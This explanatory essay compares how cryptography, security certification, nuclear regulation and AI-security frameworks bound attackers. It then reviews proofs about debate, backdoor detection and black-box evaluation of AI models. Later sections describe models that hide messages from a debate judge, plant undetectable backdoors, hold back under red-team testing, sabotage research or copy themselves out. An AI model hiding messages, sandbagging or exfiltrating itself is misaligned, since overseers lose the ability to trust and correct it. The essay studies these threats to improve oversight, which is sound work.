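| Measure | Kyber-512 (bits) | NTRU-509 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, attacks known in 2020 | 151 | 139 |
| Operations, after MATZOV | 137 | 125 |
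| After MATZOV, with 20 bits for memory | 157 | 145 |

Only Kyber-512 qualifies by the first measure, neither scheme qualifies by the second, and both qualify by the third. NIST could therefore have used the 2020 operation counts to justify keeping only Kyber-512, but the argument it used after MATZOV's attack does not justify that choice.

NIST later said the report had reflected the categories that submitters claimed, without asserting that the schemes met them. Bernstein objected that both teams had claimed category 1 when memory costs were included.

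Leaving out NTRU-509 removed a strong competitor. Its public keys and ciphertexts are 699 bytes each, while Kyber-512's are 800 and 768 bytes, a total difference of 170 bytes. Bernstein's timings on a recent Intel processor show that NTRU-509 needs about 89,000 more cycles than Kyber-512 to generate a key, encrypt and decrypt. But NIST's performance chart counted each byte as 1,000 cycles, so NTRU-509's smaller size saves the equivalent of 170,000 cycles, which is more than the extra computation.

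This does not show that NTRU should have won. Bernstein had an interest in the outcome as the designer of a rival scheme, and he acknowledged that Kyber-768 offers a better combination of size and security than NTRU does at that size. NIST also found the mathematical problem behind Kyber marginally more convincing. But without Kyber-512, no version of Kyber would have fitted an application limited to 1,000 bytes, while NTRU-677 would have, with keys and ciphertexts of 931 bytes.

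### What NIST standardised

NIST published Kyber as a standard under the name ML-KEM on 13 August 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). NIST kept the smallest version, now called ML-KEM-512, in the standard. It had already said it was no longer considering NTRU and had recommended the category 3 version of Kyber as the default.

Many people on the mailing list thought that a shortfall of a few bits did not matter in practice. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, argued that the attacks needed impractical amounts of memory and that smaller keys leave more room in network packets, which typically hold about 1,300 bytes. He also pointed out that NIST had asked for security "comparable to" AES-128, and he would have accepted a change to the definition of category 1 if Kyber-512 fell short. These are reasonable arguments for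 using Kyber-512, but they help less in choosing between schemes. If a few missing bits do not matter for Kyber-512, it is hard to see why they should rule out NTRU-509.

Daniel Apon, another participant and one of Bernstein's harshest critics, conceded that cryptographers still had not agreed on how to account for the memory an attack uses. He said that hardly anyone who publishes openly understands both lattice attacks and very large computers well enough to settle the question. In March 2026, the cryptography company PQShield (2026) published an evaluation concluding that every version of ML-KEM meets its security category under what it called conservative cost models, including MATZOV's. Bernstein was still criticising the security case in June, when he noted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that the theorem connecting Kyber to its underlying lattice problem is "non-tight", meaning that Kyber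 could be easier to break than the problem is to solve.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems of the kind that ML-KEM uses. As the problems grow in a certain way, the computation it needs rises much more slowly than that of earlier attacks. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a group of 21 cryptographers found that at the sizes used in practice, it needs vastly more computation than the attacks already known. Breaking ML-KEM-512 with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The new algorithm therefore ranks first if attacks are compared by how their computation grows, but last if they are compared by the computation needed to break ML-KEM-512. NIST's categories use the second measure, so ML-KEM-512 keeps its category. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements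 to the algorithm and advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST process to choose additional signature schemes, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The model used a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not established whether anyone could find one.

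Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. A researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography gave occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Because the attack was run in full, nobody had to estimate how much harder its memory use would make it. Keyfactor, a digital security company, reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme from the standardisation process.

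NIST's categories help explain why HAWK was withdrawn even though its larger keys were still impractical to attack. HAWK-256 was a challenge version for researchers to attack, and its security level of 2^64 was far below category 1, so breaking it did not by itself disqualify the versions meant for use. But the attack halved the effective key size, and because the security target was fixed, HAWK's keys would have to double in size to provide the same security as before. Anthropic noted that this would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

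The attacker's permitted budget had not changed either. Claude had found a better way to use it, which meant the earlier estimate of HAWK's security had been too high. Estimates for HAWK's rivals could also be too high, as those schemes had not necessarily received $100,000 worth of the same scrutiny. Anthropic said that this attack does not affect the rivals and that the company had begun to audit other schemes.

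A better attack on AES, by contrast, would lower the category thresholds for every scheme at once. Claude also made an attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with seven of its ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. This does not affect the full cipher, so the thresholds have not changed.

### Choosing a unit for alignment

For alignment proposals, "the same capability bound" would be just as ambiguous without an agreed way to measure the attacker's resources. Take the two safeguards discussed earlier, random checks and review by a copy. Suppose the least compute-intensive model that can predict the checks takes 10^25 operations to train and 10^22 to carry out its attack, while the least compute-intensive model that can coordinate with its copy takes 10^24 for each.

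If all operations count equally, random checks are about five times harder to defeat than review by a copy, at 1.0 × 10^25 operations against 2 × 10^24. But an analyst might count each attack operation as 100 training operations, because the model has to perform it under supervision and may be noticed. The totals are then 1.1 × 10^25 for random checks and 1.01 × 10^26 for review by a copy, so review by a copy is about nine times harder to defeat. The ranking reverses once each attack operation counts as more than about nine training operations.

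Researchers would therefore need to set this exchange rate before testing either method. If they can't agree on one, they could follow NIST's original rule and compare the methods at every rate they consider plausible. If one method does better at all of them, they can conclude it is better without settling on a rate.

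## How do security engineers set limits on attackers they cannot define mathematically?

Researchers can count a model's operations, even if they disagree about how to weigh them. An intruder's skill or willingness to die has no natural unit, but someone still has to decide how much of either a product or building must withstand. In practice, an institution writes a description of the attacker, and everyone uses that description. Institutions have done this in three quite different ways for computer products, nuclear power plants and AI companies.

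### Points for computer products

Evaluators who certify the security of hardware and software follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria is an international standard maintained by countries that recognise each other's certificates. Each product has a security specification, usually written by its developer, that states how strong an attacker the product must resist. An evaluator then looks for attacks and rates each one by adding up points for what an attacker would need to carry it out.

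Suppose an office issues hardware tokens that hold the keys for signing documents, and an attacker could recover a key by measuring how much power a token uses as it signs. The following table shows how this attack scores.

| Factor | Range of points | The token attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
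| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | A manual shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) | Two weeks with one token | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Power-analysis tools | 4 |

The total is 21. Evaluators sort totals into bands:

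| Total | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

A level 4 product has to resist attackers up to Moderate, so the token qualifies. At level 5 it would also have to resist High attackers, and this one attack would make it fail. If an attack needs more time with the product than anyone could get, the evaluator treats it as impossible in that setting, however it scores on the other factors.

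The points put an attacker's expertise and time on a common scale, which alignment researchers lack. Replacing a layman with an expert adds six points, and so does lengthening the attack from one month to three. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has its own table and ranges for one kind of hardware. A score of 21 may therefore not mean the same thing under both tables.

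The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators do not have to test for attacks that need a stronger attacker than the chosen level assumes. Evaluators also search harder at higher levels. At the lowest level they check public sources for known weaknesses, while at levels 4 and 5 they work through the design documents according to a plan, so two products with no known attacks may have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

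Common Criteria (2022) was the standard's first major revision since 2017, and its maintainers publish corrections and interpretations between editions. Meanwhile, attacks get easier. If someone publishes a script for the token attack, a competent technician might carry it out in two weeks without the manual. The score would then fall to 2 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 13, and the token would meet only level 2, although the bound has not changed.

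### One attacker for every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not the plant operator, sets the level of threat for US nuclear power plants. It writes a single description of the attackers, called the design basis threat, and says each plant must be able to defend against it "with high assurance".

The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. They can arrive in one group or several, and can also use vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. It gives no numbers, because the NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers and bomb size in a restricted version.

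The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC had recently introduced a schedule under which a professional team stages mock attacks on each plant every three years. The design basis threat limits the team's size, weapons, explosives and tactics.

The design basis threat is less severe than the worst attack the NRC can imagine. Plants do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", an exemption that dates from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The NRC also leaves defence against air attack mainly to the federal government. Plants must still prepare for the consequences, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) records a 2009 rule requiring them to have procedures for specific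 aircraft threats.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NRC staff used intelligence about what terrorists had done elsewhere to draft a stronger design basis threat, which they sent to the nuclear industry and others in January 2003. The industry's trade association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said that defending against one of these weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year, and that such weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. The staff cut the bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped a number of the weapons. In April, the NRC's commissioners removed two more weapons that the staff had wanted to keep.

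GAO found the process generally logical but said it gave the appearance that the NRC had fitted the threat to what the industry considered reasonable. The same staff assessed the intelligence and collected the industry's objections. The commissioners were entitled to consider what a private guard force could manage, but they had no written criteria for deciding this. GAO recommended that they adopt some and that a different office deal with the industry. Brian, speaking for a watchdog group in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, went further and called the industry's influence inappropriate.

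The NRC answered that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. It had done both analyses at once to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to doing one after the other. It resisted detailed criteria because they could restrict the commissioners' discretion. GAO later recorded that the threat staff would finish an initial assessment before collecting any feedback, and that another branch would evaluate the feedback first.

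Congress had meanwhile passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors when revising the threat, including large explosives and attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC issued its new rule in March 2007, after four commissioners approved it and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved in part.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Anyone who steals an AI model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes. It describes an operation for each class, and the class includes any operation that is roughly comparable or less capable.

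| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| 4. Leading states' standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
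| 5. Leading states' top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

The budget covers only the operation itself. A state that has already developed a way into common software can reuse it cheaply, so RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what such a state can do. The last column records this earlier preparation, which states really have done. Cryptographers, by contrast, ran into trouble by granting attackers preparation that nobody could carry out.

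RAND then matched each class with a security level, a list of measures that should stop those attackers. The researchers consulted 32 experts and scored how feasible 38 attack methods were for each class, from 1 to 5. A measure against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight.

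*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scheme to companies' model-building techniques, which an employee can give away in a conversation. It added six methods of attack but kept the five classes unchanged. A company can now aim for one level for its weights and another for its techniques.

An industry group has also begun to turn level 5 into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published as a draft in March, keeps RAND's fifth class as the main adversary and is meant to let AI companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft notes that this does not imply endorsement. Researchers who helped write the RAND levels have separately proposed a national effort to reach level 5, in an essay for IFP, a US think tank.

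### Does a higher level include the lower ones?

The levels in Common Criteria are nested because each attack gets a single score. A product that resists every attack below 25 points also resists every attack below 20.

RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the classes before it. The third class fits this scheme awkwardly because it combines attackers with different capacities. A disgruntled senior researcher has little money but can already reach the weights, while a criminal gang has money but no such access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its third security level includes the measures needed for both.

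RAND's confidence also drops as the attacker gets stronger. A level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. Although the levels differ in both attacker and confidence, they can still be ranked because each includes all the measures from the levels below.

When power plants are tested against a single design basis threat, they can only pass or fail. The Department of Energy writes its own design basis threat for its nuclear sites, and GAO found that it included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC left out, even for comparable facilities. A power plant that passed its mock attack would therefore not necessarily be better guarded than an Energy Department site that failed. As a partial remedy, the NRC has approved letting plants that clearly defeat the first two mock attacks volunteer to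 face a stronger team in the third.

### Would two experts give the same score?

The Common Criteria evaluators' manual includes a worked example that is hard to reproduce from its own table. A terminal protected by a number of at least four digits allows about one guess a minute, so an attacker needs just under 42 hours on average. The manual gives the attack one point for taking up to a week. It also calls the attacker's access "easy", which it defines as less than a day and which should add another point. Access for 42 hours would count as "moderate", bringing the total to five. The manual then places the attack below Basic, although its table rates every score from 0 to 9 as Basic.

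These differences don't matter for such a weak terminal, but they could matter for the token. An evaluator who thought that a competent technician could measure the power use would give three points for expertise instead of six. The total would drop to 18, and the token would fail level 4.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the first three classes of attacker but much less about the top two. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the fifth class. RAND published a rough average, which hides how much they disagreed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A score of 3 could mean that the experts were evenly split, even if none of them thought the attack moderately feasible. Worst-case analysis relies most on the scores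 for the strongest attackers, where experts disagree most.

The NRC's staff had tried to keep their judgments consistent by using a list of screening questions, such as who had used a weapon, how often and against what kind of target. The commissioners still disagreed about the two weapons they removed. One saw them as signs of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted the evidence that terrorists might use them but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third would have kept both and thought the defence against one of them was affordable. The commissioners disagreed partly because they were answering different questions, and better intelligence would not have resolved that.

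### Cost and the height of the bar

All three institutions feel pressure to keep defences affordable, but it affects each system differently. A developer who finds level 4 of Common Criteria too expensive can apply for level 2, and the certificate will show the lower level. But when the NRC removed weapons from a restricted document, the public could not see that it had lowered its standard.

RAND kept its strongest attacker even though it judged that meeting level 5 was "currently not possible". Practical burdens did affect the debate over defences, since the experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down research. RAND can publish a level that nobody meets because its levels are voluntary. If the NRC set such a level, every plant would be in breach of its rules.

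Some sites did not have enough land to keep a large vehicle bomb at a safe distance, so one NRC commissioner proposed keeping the larger bomb in the design basis threat and exempting those sites. All other sites would have had to defend against the larger bomb, and the NRC would have known which plants could not.

The same pressure could distort a comparison of alignment proposals, even one that uses the same adversary throughout. For example, supporters of random checks might argue that no affordable method could stop a model that predicts the checks, and persuade everyone to leave that ability out of the shared bound. Random checks would then work against every remaining model, while review by a copy would still fail against models that coordinate. Although both methods would face the same adversaries, supporters of one method would have chosen them. GAO's advice applies here too, so the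 people who decide what models might do should not be the ones defending a method's budget.

### When the attacker is the system being tested

Training that makes an AI model more useful can also make the adversary more capable, whereas a better lock does not make burglars stronger. An alignment method may also change the model's goals or knowledge, so two methods can turn the same starting model into different adversaries. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to hold the training inputs constant, such as the starting model, data and computation, and count whatever each method changes as part of its result.

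Scales built for people are also inaccurate for models. Common Criteria gives six points for needing an expert because experts are scarce. If a model already has the expertise and can read the token's manual, those requirements add no points, and the token attack's score falls from 21 to 12. But a model with no way to attach a probe to the token can't carry out the attack. RAND's budgets have a similar weakness, since the wages and working hours of 100 people are a poor measure of what a model could do by running many copies of itself.

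Nuclear regulators have some experience with malicious insiders. The NRC's commissioners decided that plants could make a violent insider less likely through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations. Alignment training has a similar purpose, but a worst-case analyst can't assume that it worked.

Mock attacks are also harder to arrange for AI models than for nuclear plants. The NRC's mock attackers try to get into the plant, but a model asked by its developers to attack its own safeguards may hold back, making its abilities harder to measure.

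Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". Their first draft has no measures specifically for such models, but they expect defences against foreign states to address much of the same risk. One of these defences is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Researchers could include such a limit in a shared threat model without first agreeing on how clever the misaligned model is.

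## What has been proved about alignment methods under stated limits on the model?

Complexity theorists limit an attacker by how quickly its computing time may grow as problems get larger, rather than by physical constraints such as a burglar's tools or a cap on how fast data can leave a building. With this limit, they can prove how much a weak judge can learn from a stronger adviser it does not trust.

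### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose Vera cannot tell red from green, and Paul wants to convince her that her two otherwise identical socks have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the socks are the same colour, Paul can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This holds however much computing power Paul has, as long as he cannot see what Vera does behind her back.

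An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover in a stated class can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability. Soundness is a worst-case claim, as in cryptography, so it depends on what dishonest provers can do.

Theorists usually limit the verifier to polynomial time, as cryptographers do with attackers. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that an unlimited prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

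Shamir's method requires an exact description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore treat human judgement as an oracle that the verifier can consult but not inspect. They cite a proof that no single-prover system works for every computation that uses an oracle. They then build a single-prover system for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

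The number of queries the verifier needs depends on the dishonest prover's computing power. Suppose some questions to the oracle depend on earlier answers, so that the questions form d layers. The verifier needs about d/ε queries to resist a prover with unlimited computing power, but only about 1/ε to resist a polynomial-time prover, who cannot break the cryptography used in the method with fewer queries. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, the verifier needs roughly 1,000 queries in the first case and 100 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

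Two provers with unlimited computing power who cannot communicate can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Keeping the provers apart lets the verifier check their answers against each other, as detectives do with suspects they question separately. If the provers find a way to coordinate, they are effectively one prover, and the verifier is again limited to problems in PSPACE.

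### Debate between unlimited debaters

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) analysed this by replacing the person with a polynomial-time algorithm H and giving the models unlimited computing power.

If a single model advises the judge by offering a solution x to a question q, the judge can confirm the answer when some x passes the check:

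∃x H(q, x).

This covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as filling in a large sudoku grid. In a debate, Bob can reply to Alice, Alice can reply to Bob, and so on:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

If both play perfectly, Alice wins when she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge H decides in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, conditions of this form can express every problem in PSPACE.

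One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many there are up to 500. If she gives the true number, 95, she is claiming 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This takes ten halvings for numbers up to 1,000 and about 333 for numbers of up to 100 digits, a range in which nobody could count the primes directly.

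Unlike Shamir's method, debate still works when H consults an oracle, so the check can include human judgement. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, which an unlimited debater can always work out. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical training to produce models that could solve every problem in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. For a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length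 of the input. The result still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Several proposals on one scale

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used the same approach to compare debate with other proposals:

- Imitation learning trains a model to copy a person.
- Imitative amplification trains it to copy a person who can consult the model.
- Approval-based amplification trains it to produce answers that such a person approves of.
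- Recursive reward modelling uses models to help people evaluate other models.
- Market making trains one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to find arguments that change the prediction.

Some versions allow pointers, which are references to texts too long for the person to read in full.

Hubinger assumed that training could produce an arbitrarily strong model, and that a person could consult the model during training but could alone solve any problem in P (those solvable in polynomial time) and nothing harder. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the person has a strategy that makes every optimal model give the right answer.

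| Class | Problems in the class | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate; both kinds of amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a computer in some finite time | Imitative amplification with pointers; market making with pointers |

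The comparison gives every proposal the same kind of model, but each entry is only a lower bound, so a proposal could be stronger than listed. A reader soon sketched a proof that amplification without pointers, and similar proposals, reach at least EXP, and Hubinger agreed that the list had understated them. Pointers are also an extra tool for the defender, and they work only if nobody can tamper with the texts they refer to. Debate might have ranked higher with them too.

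A more basic limitation is that the analysis assumes optimal models. In imitative amplification, for example, it assumes that the model does as well as possible on every question anyone could ask. The analysis therefore excludes models that do well in training and badly afterwards, which are the main worry in worst-case analysis. Hubinger's scale ranks proposals by the hardest questions people could trust an ideal model to answer, so it is little help in judging which proposal best withstands a bad model.

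One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model could be optimal in the required sense. Another replied that complexity classes describe how effort grows, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a tiny instance of an NP-complete problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. The second reader still found the proofs useful, just as a learning algorithm is more trustworthy if it would find the best policy with unlimited data and computation.

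### Arguments with a hidden flaw

When debaters have limited computation, a dishonest one can exploit the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that she is wrong by using a standard test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on how hard that is. He can only guess, and has to guess again whenever Alice splits the range he picked.

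An unlimited Bob would simply factor the number, so the 2018 theorem still holds. It just doesn't apply to a Bob who can't.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, points out any wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. If checking the whole argument takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

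This method works only when a complete argument of manageable length exists. In the example of the hidden factors, Alice would have to check every possible factor in writing, which would take far too long. She could no longer bluff, but an honest debater would also be unable to make a long, branching argument.

People also don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper covers oracles that answer yes with some probability. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice might predict that 75% of people would find a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks people and compares their answers with her prediction. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can increase that probability.

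The number of judgements needed is proportional to K², where K measures how much a small change in people's answers can affect the conclusion. With K = 1, settling one objection takes 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgements in the protocol as written. "Constant" here means only that the number of judgements doesn't rise with the length of the argument. The authors also verified a version of this theorem, with different numerical constants, in the proof-checking program Lean.

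### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debaters return to examining one part of an argument at a time. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and earns a reward only if she is right.

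Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1, so she gains little from a flaw she can't find.

The guarantees for Alice and Bob differ. An honest Alice can win against an estimator of any size, provided that she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, as explained below. For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low. He may need a circuit of size proportional to

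q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, n is the length of the question and η is the permitted error. Each gate of this circuit may also run Alice's own strategy. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only if q is small. The first two factors multiply to 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If a conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. Alice's argument about the ten ranges would therefore be just as unstable if the number really were prime, so she would need a different argument to win. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects its main theorem, which originally relied on a faulty definition of stability.

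Bob's guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, and his strategy may have to depend on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. If she says that exactly 50 do, there may be only one error among them, but Bob can then win by showing that her argument depends too heavily on single papers.

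With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, whatever Alice's strategy and computing power. Over 191 debates, that probability rises to at least 95%. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that if human judgement is a black box, Bob and the judge together must consult it on the order of ρ^d times to judge such an argument reliably. This total includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so the judge's share can be much smaller.

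These guarantees all concern a debater who wants the judge to reach the wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater with an additional goal, such as conveying information about something the judge didn't ask about. In the 2023 protocol with K = 1, the judge accepts Alice's probabilities if they appear to be off by less than 1/600. Alice can use shifts smaller than this to send a message and still win the debate with a correct answer. The length of the message can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

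The theorems also do not establish whether training would find the honest strategies they describe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on overseeing stronger models.

### A game about backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game much like those in cryptography, played with functions that answer 0 or 1:

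1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that differs from f at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which.

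The random trigger is the main constraint on the attacker. If attackers could see the trigger before choosing the clean and altered functions, they could pick a clean function that behaved unusually on the trigger, then remove that behavior to make the altered one. The two functions could then look exactly alike, and no defender could do better than guess.

An unlimited defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to a maximum of 1/2. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the chance of error is on the order of one in a million. The defender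 achieves this by repeatedly predicting the function's answer to the given input from small random samples of its answers to other inputs. If most of the predictions disagree with the function, the defender reports a backdoor.

A defender limited to polynomial time can still protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, and some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can't protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit's code to hide the change. A defender with unlimited computation would succeed against the same attack if ε were small enough, since the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially. Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, checking a tree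 for a backdoor takes no longer than running it.

Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on what the defender can see. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone, even with a full description of the model. In the game above, the defender also sees the suspicious input.

### Testing a model from outside

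Evaluators often see only a model's answers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves badly only on trigger inputs and is indistinguishable from a safe model on all others. Trigger inputs make up a share ε of test inputs but a larger share δ of inputs in real use. L is the difference between the average harm on trigger inputs and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

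A passive evaluator tests the model on m random inputs and estimates how much harm it will do in use. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the inputs is a trigger and the evaluator learns nothing about which model it is. The expected error in the worst case is therefore at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

An adaptive evaluator can choose each input after seeing the previous answers. For this evaluator, the bound is (εL/4) × (1 − mε).

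If ε is 1 in 10,000, δ is one half, L is 1 and m is 1,000, the bounds are 0.113 for passive testing and 0.0000225 for adaptive testing. Most of this difference comes from replacing δ with ε, so it does not show that adaptive testing is 5,000 times more accurate. To stop an adaptive evaluator from finding the triggers, the proof scatters them at random over all possible inputs, which makes them as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava notes that triggers can be much more common in use than in an adaptive evaluator's tests only if the people deploying the model have information that the evaluator lacks.

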